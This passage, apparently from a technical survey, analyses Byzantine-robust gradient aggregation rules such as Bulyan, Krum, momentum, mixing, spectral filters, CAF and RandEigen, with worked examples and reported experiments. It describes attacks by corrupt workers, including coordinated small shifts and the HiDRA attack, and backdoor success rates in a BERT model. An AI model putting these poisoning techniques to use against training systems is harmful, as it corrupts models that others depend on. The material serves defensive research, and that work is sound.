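El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan in 2018 to defend against their own one-coordinate attack. It builds on another aggregation rule, usually Krum, and is named after Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire.

1. The server runs Krum, moves the winner to a separate list, and repeats this on the remaining gradients until the list holds n − 2f of them.
2. In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the n − 2f listed values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it, including the median itself.

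In the running example, the list holds 21 gradients, and each coordinate of the output is the average of three values. The workers that supply those values can differ from one coordinate to the next.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so 39 workers are just enough to tolerate nine attackers, whereas Krum alone would tolerate 18. At most nine of the 21 listed values in a coordinate are Byzantine, so the median lies within the range of the honest values. Bulyan averages the three values closest to the median, which are at least as close to it as the three closest honest values. A value 1,340σ away, which Krum would accept, therefore cannot enter the average.

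The requirement does not quite leave enough gradients for every run of Krum, although El Mhamdi and colleagues write that it does. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 gradients, which is 21 in the running example, and the last two runs have only 20 and 19. The argument about the median still holds, because it already allows for all nine Byzantine gradients to be on the list. But the proof that Bulyan inherits Krum's (α, f)-Byzantine resilience assumes that every run is valid, so it does not hold.

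The server can compute the pairwise distances once and reuse them for each selection, so repeated selection takes O(n²d) time, the same as Krum.

The tests used Bulyan with Krum on 30 honest workers and 9 Byzantine workers that shifted a single coordinate as far as they could. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bulyan trained as well as an average of the honest gradients alone. With f still set to 9 but no workers attacking, it learned more slowly than averaging when batches were very small. The difference was small with batches of 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. In the noise model, when all 39 workers are honest, Bulyan's output lies about 2.7 from the true gradient, compared with 1.6 for the average of their gradients.

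### What Bulyan's bound limits

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of Bulyan's output is, in expectation, within a constant times σ/√d of any honest worker's value, where their σ is the total spread. They describe this as reducing the attackers' leeway to the order of 1/√d, but it doesn't necessarily make larger models safer. In the running example, σ is 10 and σ/√d is 0.01, the ordinary noise in one coordinate. If that noise stays the same as the model grows, the bound for each coordinate also stays the same, and errors of that size in all d coordinates still add up to a constant times the total spread.

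The proof also divides the total spread evenly among the coordinates. If a few coordinates are much noisier than the rest, attackers can shift those coordinates correspondingly further.

Bulyan therefore offers little protection against a small shift in every coordinate. Suppose the nine attackers all send the true gradient, shifted in each coordinate by slightly less than one standard deviation of the noise. Their vectors are identical and no farther from the honest gradients than the honest gradients are from one another, so Krum selects all nine. Each coordinate then has 12 honest values and nine copies of the shifted one. The median is usually one of the copies, and the two values closest to it are also copies. On average, the output shifts by about 0.9 standard deviations per coordinate, a total distance of about 9 over a million coordinates. With Krum alone, the distance could have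 reached 13.4. Bulyan reduces the largest shift in one coordinate about a thousandfold, but it reduces the largest overall shift by no more than a third.

### Averaging over time

Since all these errors are proportional to the spread, reducing the spread reduces them too. Larger batches do this but take more computation. Worker momentum instead reuses gradients from earlier rounds. Each honest worker i keeps a running average mᵢ and sends it in place of its latest gradient Vᵢ:

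mᵢ ← (1 − ρ) · mᵢ + ρ · Vᵢ.

The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1, and with ρ = 1 the worker sends ordinary gradients. If the parameters hardly move, the mean of mᵢ is still the true gradient, while noise from different rounds partly cancels. After many rounds the total spread is

σ√d · √(ρ/(2 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.1 the second square root is 0.23, which reduces the spread as much as making the batches 19 times as large. In the running example, the total spread falls from 10 to 2.3 and Krum's leeway from 13.4 to 3.1. The shift that nine attackers can cause in the geometric median falls from 3.1 to 0.7, which is less than the length of the true gradient, so they can no longer reverse the server's step. Krum would need a ρ of about 0.011 to bring its leeway down to that length.

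A smaller ρ also introduces error, because the running average then includes more gradients from earlier parameters. In the convergence bound of *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), the noise terms shrink like √ρ as ρ falls, while the error from outdated gradients grows roughly like the step size divided by ρ. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 found the same trade-off. With 5 of 25 workers attacking, accuracy was 73 per cent without momentum, 83 per cent at ρ = 0.3, 74 per cent at 0.1 and 51 per cent at 0.03.

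### Why a rule needs memory

Momentum also lets the server distinguish situations that look identical in any single round. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each honest gradient is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 1. In a typical round, about 8 of the 39 workers send 5 and the rest send 0. Krum, the medoid and both medians return 0 in almost every round, so training makes practically no progress even without an attack.

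Now suppose all honest gradients are 0 and eight attackers send 5 in every round. The server receives the same numbers as before, but the right answer is now 0. A rule that uses only the current round and ignores which worker sent which number must give the same answer in both situations, so every round it is wrong in at least one of them.

Over many rounds, every worker's running average stays close to 1 in the first situation. In the second, 31 workers have an average of 0 and eight have an average of 5. Krum applied to these averages returns roughly 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second.

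In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi gave examples in which standard robust rules fail to converge even without attackers. They also proved that attackers who coordinate across rounds can defeat rules without memory, even if a rule limits the damage in each round. Their remedy included worker momentum. Malinovsky and colleagues caution that such lower bounds do not mean every memoryless algorithm fails on every problem.

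### Workers with different data

Momentum cancels noise that changes from round to round, but not differences that persist. If a hospital treats mostly elderly patients, its gradients differ from other hospitals' in every round. Such differences make an unusual but honest worker hard to tell from an attacker, and they hurt Krum even when nobody attacks.

Krum returns a single gradient, usually from the larger or more tightly clustered group of similar workers, so the model learns mainly from that group's data. Tripathi and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, drawing 10 of 100 workers in each round. Without attackers, accuracy averaged over the whole run was 27 per cent with Krum, 52 per cent with Multi-Krum and 58 per cent with the geometric median.

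Krum's choice of group can depend on chance. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails. Two of their four workers had data on engines with one type of fault, and the other two had data on engines with two types. With one worker attacking, Krum's average error over five random seeds was 23.8 flight cycles, with a standard deviation of 10.0. Four seeds gave errors near 19 and one gave an error near 41. The figures were identical for three different attacks, because for a given seed Krum tended to select the same worker whatever the attacker sent.

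Four workers are too few for Krum's guarantee, which needs five to tolerate one attacker. With four, each score covers a single neighbour, so the two closest gradients always tie for the lowest score and Krum selects one of them. With six workers, Krum's error fell to 19.2 (standard deviation 1.5). When two of the four workers in this study sent reversed and enlarged updates, Krum's error was 24, whereas averaging, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median all ended at 84.

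Mitra and colleagues also tried giving each worker its own output layers and sharing only the rest of the network. This suits workers with different data, but by itself it did not reliably stop a backdoor, whose success rate averaged 63 per cent and ranged from 14 to 100 per cent depending on the seed. When Krum aggregated the shared layers, the success rate fell to 3 per cent, but the prediction error rose from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles.

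### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

A more general approach is to combine the workers' gradients before applying the rule, so that each input represents more of the data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed *bucketing* in 2022. The server shuffles the gradients at random, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to Krum or a median. This resembles the geometric median of means, except that the groups change every round.

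If half the honest workers send 0 and half send 1, about half the averages of random pairs are 0.5, and the rest are 0 or 1. Krum can then return 0.5, which no worker sent. Pairing also halves the variance, but one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. In the running example, pairing the 39 workers produces 20 buckets, and attackers typically spoil eight of them and at worst nine. Krum needs 21 inputs to tolerate nine bad ones, so its guarantee no longer applies. In the noise model, the largest shift of the geometric median rises from 3.1 to about 6 in a typical round and 10 in the worst. Bucketing is therefore more useful when workers' data differ a lot and there are few attackers.

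*Fixing by Mixing* objects that a random division reduces the variance only on average and can greatly weaken the worst-case protection. Its alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, involves no chance. The server replaces every gradient Vᵢ with the average of the n − f gradients nearest to it, counting Vᵢ itself:

Yᵢ = (Vᵢ:₁ + Vᵢ:₂ + … + Vᵢ:ₙ₋f) / (n − f),

where Vᵢ:ⱼ is the j-th nearest gradient to Vᵢ. It then applies Krum or another rule to Y₁, …, Yₙ.

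In the earlier two-cluster example, 19 workers send 1 and 20 send 0, and Krum returns 0 although the honest average is 0.63. Mixing replaces each 0 with the average of 20 zeros and 10 ones, which is 0.33, and each 1 with the average of 19 ones and 11 zeros, which is 0.63. Krum now returns 0.33, so its error falls from 0.63 to 0.30.

With only one attacker among 39, each mix would contain 38 of the 39 gradients, so all the mixes would be almost the same. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing reduces the variance of the honest inputs by a factor of order f/n while moving their average only a little. The robustness coefficients of Krum and the medians, which otherwise stay above a constant even when attackers are rare, then fall to the best possible order, f/n.

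Mixing also helps against ordinary noise, but it does not remove the dependence on dimension. If the nine attackers all send the same vector, just under 10 from the true gradient, that vector is closer to each honest gradient than the other honest gradients are. Every mix therefore contains all nine false vectors and 21 honest ones, and shifts by 9/30 of 10, or 3. If the attackers send a vector farther away, the honest workers' mixes exclude it, and Krum returns one of those mixes. Mixing thus reduces the largest shift from 13.4 to about 3, but the shift is still proportional to σ√d. In the running example, computing the mixes takes about 1.2 billion additions, in addition to the work of computing Krum's distances.

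Malinovsky and colleagues compared both methods on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data with 5 of 25 workers attacking. Without mixing, larger buckets improved the geometric median and especially the coordinate-wise median. With mixing, the two medians gave almost the same accuracy at every bucket size. Mixing on its own helped the geometric median against two attacks but hurt it against a third, in which the attackers reversed the honest average. No combination did as well as plain averaging under these three attacks. The attacks were mild enough that the average of all 25 vectors still pointed in a useful direction.

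### Krum layer by layer

A neural network's layers can differ enormously in size. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) includes tests on a network whose first convolutional layer has about 600 parameters and whose first dense layer has 1.6 million. In such a network, distances between whole updates depend almost entirely on the dense layer. The server can instead split each update into layers, run Krum on each layer separately, and join the selected layers, which may come from different workers.

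Applying the rule to each layer separately limits how much error attackers can concentrate in a small layer. In the noise model with 9 attackers among 39 workers, the error they can add to one coordinate of a 600-parameter layer falls from 1,340σ to about 33σ. But they can add error to every layer at once, and those errors add up to the same total as before.

García-Márquez and colleagues argue that the guaranteed angle α also improves, because sin α is proportional to the square root of the dimension and each layer has fewer dimensions than the whole model. But sin α is also inversely proportional to the length of the gradient, which is shorter for a layer than for the whole model. If a million parameters form four equal layers and the true gradient is divided evenly among them, each layer has half the total spread and half the gradient length, so the ratio of spread to length stays at 10.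 The worst layer's ratio is always at least as large as the whole model's, so taking the largest angle over all layers, as their proof does, gives no improvement.

A second change, combined with the layerwise rule, replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two updates, so the server also shortens any update longer than the median length. The table gives the average test accuracy over the last ten rounds. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, divided here so that each worker holds pictures of one person.

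| Data | Attack | Krum | Layerwise | Cosine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | false labels | 83.6 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, uneven | none | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| CelebA, uneven | false labels | 72.3 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The largest gains, about 16 percentage points, were on the uneven CelebA data and were almost the same with and without an attacker. When there was no attacker, most of the gain came from the change of distance. False labels were the only attack in the study, and they barely affected ordinary Krum. The results therefore show that the modified rule often learns better, but they are weak evidence about its resistance to attacks that exploit high dimension. The rule labelled "Bulyan" in the study is Multi-Krum, since it averages the five gradients with the lowest Krum scores. Working layer by layer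 made almost no difference to that rule, but cosine distance raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83 to 95 per cent.

### Krum in a smaller space

SpectralKrum, which Tripathi and colleagues introduced in December 2025, runs Krum in fewer dimensions. The server keeps the last 50 aggregated updates and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. It projects each new update onto these directions and runs Krum on the resulting shorter vectors to select n − f − 2 updates. It then discards any selected update with an unusually large component outside those directions and averages the remaining full-dimensional updates.

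Projection reduces the noise that weakens distance-based rules. In the running example, projecting the noise onto 50 directions cuts its spread from 10 to 0.07. But this helps only if false updates differ noticeably from honest ones, either within those directions or outside them. The next table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds in the CIFAR-10 test with uneven data. Each attack column has two attackers. In the min–max attack, false updates stay within the normal variation of the honest ones. In the steering attack, the attackers estimate the server's chosen directions and adapt their updates to them.

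| Rule | No attack | False labels | Min–max | Steering | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 7 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 8 ms |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 1,312 ms |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 | 76 ms |

Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that SpectralKrum has no advantage against false labels or the min–max attack, because those updates stay within the directions of honest training. They write that it matches or exceeds Multi-Krum under the steering attack and under another that slowly corrupts the stored history, but in their figures it is slightly behind under the first and level under the second, at 47.5 per cent. It was also behind Multi-Krum in the other two attacks they tried, and it took about 160 times as long.

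The final filter may be part of the problem. The server sets the filter's threshold from past aggregates, which are less noisy than individual updates. It also used those aggregates to choose the directions. For both reasons, many honest updates could exceed the threshold. If all the selected updates exceed it, the server keeps only the one that exceeds it by the least and loses the benefit of averaging.

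### Momentum, medians and Muon

Malinovsky and colleagues' *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, from November 2026, combines several of these repairs with Muon, a newer optimiser. Each worker sends its momentum, with ρ = 0.1 in most tests. The server combines the vectors with an approximate geometric median, usually after bucketing them in pairs. Muon then treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the combined momentum so that its singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are roughly equal. The size of the step no longer depends on the length of the aggregate, so attackers can change the step's direction but cannot make it larger.

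In the main test, 25 workers trained an image classifier with 11 million parameters on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. In a version of the small-shift attack, five attackers shifted every coordinate by about 0.45 standard deviations against the honest average. Muon's accuracy fell from 88 to 74 per cent. The next best optimiser, which uses only the sign of each coordinate, reached 41 per cent with the same aggregation.

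Most of that gap reflects faster learning, since the sign-based optimiser reached only 54 per cent without attackers. For a fairer comparison, Malinovsky and colleagues started Muon and a simpler method from the same trained model. The simpler method rescales each layer's update without equalising its singular values. Muon lost 1.9 points less accuracy than the simpler method when the attackers sent a reversed and enlarged average. It lost 0.8 points less under a strong shift, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

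Another experiment tested the geometric median. In each round, the attackers tried four false vectors against it and used the most harmful one. Accuracy fell from 88 to 37 per cent with the geometric median, and from 89 to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, with plain averaging. The median gave real protection against an attack chosen to defeat it, but the model still lost more than half its accuracy.

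Seven honest workers and two attackers trained the largest model, a language model with 38 million parameters, on short children's stories. The table gives its perplexity per byte on unseen stories. Lower is better, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Optimiser | No attack | Strong shift | Reversed and enlarged average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| SGD with steps of fixed length | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
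| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

All four optimisers used the geometric median without bucketing, and all but AdamW used worker momentum. Ordinary SGD, whose step grows with the length of the aggregate, degraded far more than the others. The shift in this test was about eight standard deviations in every coordinate, much larger than the small shifts that exploit Krum's leeway. The geometric median limits the pull of such distant vectors. The method's convergence bound still contains the total spread of the honest gradients. Momentum multiplies that spread by a constant below 1, but the spread still grows with the number of parameters.

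## Rules whose error bound does not grow with dimension

The rules described so far compare gradients by distance or one coordinate at a time, so attackers who all push in the same direction can each look ordinary. Another approach, from statistics, is to examine the gradients along every direction. For any unit vector v, a minority of attackers cannot move the median of the one-dimensional projections ⟨V₁, v⟩, …, ⟨Vₙ, v⟩ far. The *Tukey median* is a point chosen to agree well with these medians in all directions.

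Let ε be the corrupted fraction f/n (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). For Gaussian vectors with σ = 1 and enough samples, the Tukey median's error is of order ε in any dimension, without the √d factor that the other medians have. But there are infinitely many directions to check, and computing the median is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Diakonikolas and Kane add that the heuristics for approximating it lose accuracy as the dimension grows. A related method checks only a finite set of directions, but their number grows exponentially with d.

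### Spectral filtering

Spectral filtering checks only one direction at a time, the one in which the gradients vary most. This works because attackers cannot move the average far without increasing the variance. Suppose that a fraction ε of the vectors shifts the average by δ along some direction v. Those vectors must then lie, on average, at least δ/ε away along v, so they add at least

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

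to the variance in that direction. Conversely, if no direction has more variance than honest gradients would show, the average cannot be far off. The filter proceeds as follows.

1. The server gives every vector a weight of 1 and computes the weighted average.
2. It finds the direction v of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance along v is no larger than honest gradients should show, it returns the average.
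4. Otherwise it measures each vector's squared deviation from the average along v and lowers the weights in proportion. The most extreme vector's weight falls to zero.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new weights and the new average.

Step 4 also lowers the weights of some honest vectors. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a filter cannot avoid this, but it can ensure that false vectors lose more weight than honest ones. Their proof requires the honest vectors to be *stable*, meaning that removing any small fraction of them hardly changes their mean or variance in any direction.

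The first efficient algorithms of this kind, from 2016, needed too many samples and too much time for practical use. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues reduced the required number of samples to nearly the minimum and tested the method on real data.

### A coordinated shift in ten dimensions

Suppose 20 honest workers send vectors of length 3 in ten dimensions, two along each axis: (3, 0, …, 0), (−3, 0, …, 0) and so on. Their average is zero. Four attackers all send (0.95, 0.95, …, 0.95), which also has length 3.

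Distances to the honest vectors do not expose the attackers. Two honest vectors are 4.2 or 6 apart, while a false vector is only 3.5 or 4.9 from an honest one. Krum gives the false vectors the lowest score, 242, against at least 301 for any honest vector. (A server might notice four identical vectors, but the attackers could add small differences.)

The attackers do show up in the variance. The honest vectors alone have a variance of 0.9 in every direction. Including the attackers raises the variance to 2.0 along the direction of the attack and lowers it to 0.75 in every perpendicular direction. Along the direction of the attack, the false vectors lie 2.5 from the average, and the honest ones lie 0.45 or 1.45 from it. Step 4 therefore lowers the attackers' weights to 0 and the honest weights to 0.97 or 0.66. The largest variance is then 0.9, so the filter stops.

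| Rule | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|
| Krum | 3.00 |
| Geometric median | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.50 |
| Spectral filter | 0.18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.00 |

The coordinate-wise median is exact here only because most honest values in each coordinate are zero.

### The error bounds

Let s be the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients along any direction. The next table gives the bounds that Choudhary and colleagues list for any distribution with bounded variance, without constants or logarithms.

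| Rule | Largest error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median, coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | √(εd) · s | nd |
| Spectral filtering | √ε · s | εnd³ |
| Tukey median | √ε · s | no polynomial algorithm known |

The filter's bound requires on the order of d/ε samples for stability, which would be more than four million workers in the running example.

Step 3 also assumes that the server knows how much variance honest gradients should show. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* removes this requirement with a variant called CAF (covariance bound-agnostic filter), which needs only f. CAF keeps lowering weights until they add up to less than n − 2f, then returns the average from the round in which the largest variance was smallest. CAF meets the stricter definition of robustness, which uses the largest directional variance, with a coefficient of

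6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)².

This coefficient, 3.67 in the running example, also appears in the trimmed mean's upper bound, but there it multiplies the total variance. In the noise model, CAF's error is therefore at most about 3.5, while the trimmed mean's bound is about 19.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* had already introduced a rule that meets this stricter definition in 2023, SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging). SMEA examines every group of n − f gradients and averages the group whose covariance matrix has the smallest top eigenvalue. Like Brute, it would have to examine 212 million groups in the running example.

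In 2026, Gaucher and colleagues generalised the definition to allow any norm of the honest gradients' covariance matrix as the measure of variance. The operator norm gives the largest variance in any direction. They show that their analysis of descent with inexact gradients still works with this norm, so both gradient descent and an accelerated method can use CAF for convex losses whose average is strongly convex. The error that remains after many steps then depends on how much the workers' gradients differ at the optimum in their most variable direction, rather than on the sum of their differences over all directions.

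### Splitting gradients into blocks

A covariance matrix for d parameters has d² entries, and computing its top eigenvector exactly takes on the order of d³ operations. For a million parameters, that is 10¹² entries and 10¹⁸ operations. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that the computation would take about 150 seconds on one processor core even for 10,000 parameters. Practical implementations therefore cut each gradient into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates, filter each block separately, and join the results.

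Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HiDRA against this shortcut. In each block, the attackers all send the same vector, which is the honest average shifted in the direction opposite to it. They shift it as far as they can while keeping the variance below the filter's threshold, so the filter stops immediately and removes nothing. The threshold has to allow for honest variation, and the implementations Choudhary and colleagues attacked set it at about 4.5 times the estimated honest variance.

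Each block's output can then shift by order √ε · s. The shifts in different blocks are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. With d/1,000 blocks, the total error is of order √(εd) · s, the same as for the medians.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupt, on networks of 320,000 and 1.7 million parameters. The measured error grew in proportion to √d, almost exactly as predicted. In several settings accuracy fell from above 80 per cent to below 10 per cent, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than five points. Attackers who saw only their own workers' gradients still reduced accuracy by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10.

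They argue that the obstacle is fundamental. They prove that, for a particular class of inputs, any rule with the stronger bound can also be used to find the direction of largest variance with little extra computation. A much faster rule would therefore provide a much faster way to find that direction.

But when there are few workers, the server can find this direction in far fewer than d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues themselves note that approximate methods take time of order n²d. Every direction in which the gradients vary is a combination of their deviations from the average, so the server can find the top one from the n × n matrix of inner products between gradients. In the running example this takes 780 million multiplications, about as many as computing Krum's distances, and later rounds can reuse the matrix. Even the largest HiDRA test would have needed about 9 billion, which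 takes a modern graphics processor well under a second. The block-splitting failure is therefore a flaw in those implementations, and a server with few workers can avoid it.

### A filter in quasi-linear time

A running time proportional to n²d is still too slow when there are many workers. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called RandEigen, whose running time is proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors.

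1. The server projects every gradient onto k random directions, where k is about 100 · ln d. For a million parameters, k is about 1,400. Random projection approximately preserves the distances between vectors.
2. In this smaller space, it estimates the top eigenvector by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the covariance matrix. Each multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector the most.
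3. It removes each gradient with a probability proportional to its distance from the average along that direction, so the most extreme one always goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing from one round to the next, 2f rounds have passed, or no more than (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain.
5. It averages the remaining gradients in their original, full-length form.

RandEigen needs neither blocks nor a variance threshold. Cheng (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, had already achieved a running time proportional to nd for a fixed ε, although Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first rule with a strong bound and quasi-linear running time. Cheng's method relies on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, and Choudhary and colleagues know of no solver fast enough for it in high dimension. They also give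 the method's running time as proportional to 1/ε⁶, which is about 6,600 in the running example.

RandEigen's guarantee is weaker than its description as near-optimal suggests. The theorem assumes that ε is at most 1/12 and that the honest gradients are stable, and it bounds the expected error by

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · s.

This bound does not depend on d, but it is not of order √ε either. The factor in front of s is 116 when ε = 1/12 and about 900 when ε = 0.01. The bound gets worse as attackers become rarer because the proof treats every vector within a distance proportional to s/ε of the honest mean as harmless. With 39 workers, the theorem covers at most three attackers and allows an error of about 200 in the noise model.

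The test results were much more encouraging than the theorem. The image classifiers had about 260,000 parameters and were trained with 100 workers. BERT, a language model with roughly 130 million parameters, was trained with 20 workers to classify sentences as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In every row with an attack, 20 per cent of the workers were corrupt.

| Data | Attack | Plain average | Filtering in blocks | RandEigen |
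|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 94.5 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| MNIST | aimed at the trimmed mean | 14.7 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| MNIST | HiDRA | 10.0 | 9.8 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | HiDRA | 8.8 | 10.1 | 76.8 |
| Sentences (BERT) | HiDRA | 44.8 | 43.7 | 92.7 |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per round on the image tasks, compared with about 37 seconds for filtering in blocks of 1,000. It also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100 to 7 per cent. It kept working with up to a third of the workers corrupt, but beyond that either accuracy dropped sharply or the attacks succeeded as often as they did without a defence.

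HiDRA is not a severe test of RandEigen, though, because it places the false vectors just below a fixed threshold, which RandEigen does not have. Lee and colleagues did not test an attack designed around RandEigen's stopping conditions. They also acknowledge that an attack could shift each update only slightly and still achieve its goal over many rounds.

Random projection onto 1,400 directions saves work only when there are more than about 2,800 workers. With 39 workers and gradients of a million coordinates, the projection takes about 54 billion multiplications, about 70 times as many as computing the pairwise inner products of the original gradients.

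### A small trusted dataset

The filters above fail if half the workers are Byzantine. Liu and colleagues' method works as long as at least one worker is honest, because it gives the server a small set of clean examples that the attackers cannot see.

The server first filters the workers' gradients along their p most variable directions, until the p-th largest variance falls below a threshold. Attackers may still have some influence in those directions, so the server discards the workers' average there and uses the gradient of its own clean data instead. In all other directions it uses the average of the remaining workers' gradients:

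output = P·V₀ + (I − P)·V̄,

where V₀ is the clean gradient, V̄ is the average of the remaining workers' gradients, and P projects a vector onto the p chosen directions.

This makes good use of a small clean dataset, because its noise enters in only p directions. If V₀ is as noisy as one worker's gradient in the running example, its full error is about 10, but its error in 11 directions is only about 0.03. With α for the honest fraction of workers, the theory requires p to be larger than 8/α, so 11 is the minimum here. Suppose that each worker has N examples, the clean set has N₀, and σ₁ is the largest standard deviation of a single example's gradient in any direction. If the attackers corrupt workers at random, the error is then of order

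σ₁/√α · (1/√N₀ + 1/√N).

Liu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order in general. Earlier methods with trusted data had an extra factor of √d.

But the bound assumes that the number of workers is at least of order d/α, or about 1.3 million in the running example. With 39 workers, the filter's threshold must be so high that the theorem's error bound is about 46.

The experiments used 500 workers and 50 clean examples. In linear regression with 80 per cent of the workers corrupt, the method matched earlier ones at 20 parameters and beat them at 50 and 100. It also did better on MNIST with a network of about 25,000 parameters, although this is far outside the theorem's range. With 20 per cent corrupt, its advantage on MNIST was slight. The only attacks tested were random vectors and reversed gradients, and p was 5 or 2, where the theorem requires more than 40 or 10.

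### When workers are far fewer than parameters

With 30 honest workers, the stricter definition of robustness can improve an error guarantee by a factor of at most √29, because 30 gradients can differ from their mean in at most 29 independent directions. In the running example, CAF's error guarantee is 3.5, compared with 19 for the trimmed mean. This is nearly the largest improvement possible, but 3.5 is still several times the length of the true gradient.

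Actual attacks may do less damage than the guarantee allows. Suppose that the attackers all send the same vector, at a distance γ from the honest average and perpendicular to the honest noise. They add a variance of γ² · f(n − f)/n² in that direction. CAF keeps them in the average only if this is less than s², the largest variance that would remain without them. If they go further, it removes them all in the first round. Since the average moves by γ · f/n, the largest shift is

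s · √(f/(n − f)).

For 39 workers this is 1.0, compared with 3.1 for the geometric median and 13.4 for Krum. A shift of 1.0 is just enough to cancel the true gradient but not to reverse it. Throughout the table, 23 per cent of workers are attackers and the model has a million parameters.

| Workers | Sampling error of the honest average | Shift of the geometric median | Shift of CAF |
|---|---|---|---|
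| 39 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 390 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 3,900 | 0.18 | 3.1 | 0.11 |

Under this attack, adding workers reduces CAF's shift even though the share of attackers stays the same. The shift is always a little over half the sampling error, so the attackers increase the total distance from the true gradient by about 14 per cent. With the geometric median, they double it at 39 workers and increase it about 17-fold at 3,900.

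But CAF's error still grows with the number of parameters. When workers are few, s is about σ√(d/(n − f)), so a bound of order √ε · s contains √d.

For the same reason, splitting gradients into blocks does less harm in this regime than large-sample theory suggests. If the server ran CAF on 1,000 blocks of 1,000 coordinates, its error bound in the running example would rise only from 3.5 to 4.1. HiDRA was so damaging partly because the filters it attacked used a fixed threshold well above the variance of the honest gradients.

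Experiments with few workers also favour spectral filtering. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* trained a network of 431,080 parameters with 10 honest workers, adding privacy noise to the gradients. There were five attackers on MNIST or three on Fashion-MNIST. When they used false labels, the spectral filter CAF reached about 90 per cent accuracy, almost the same as training without attackers, while the best of the trimmed mean and the two medians barely exceeded 50 per cent. When they sent reversed gradients, CAF reached nearly 80 per cent and again did best. Multi-Krum matched CAF only on Fashion-MNIST with false labels.
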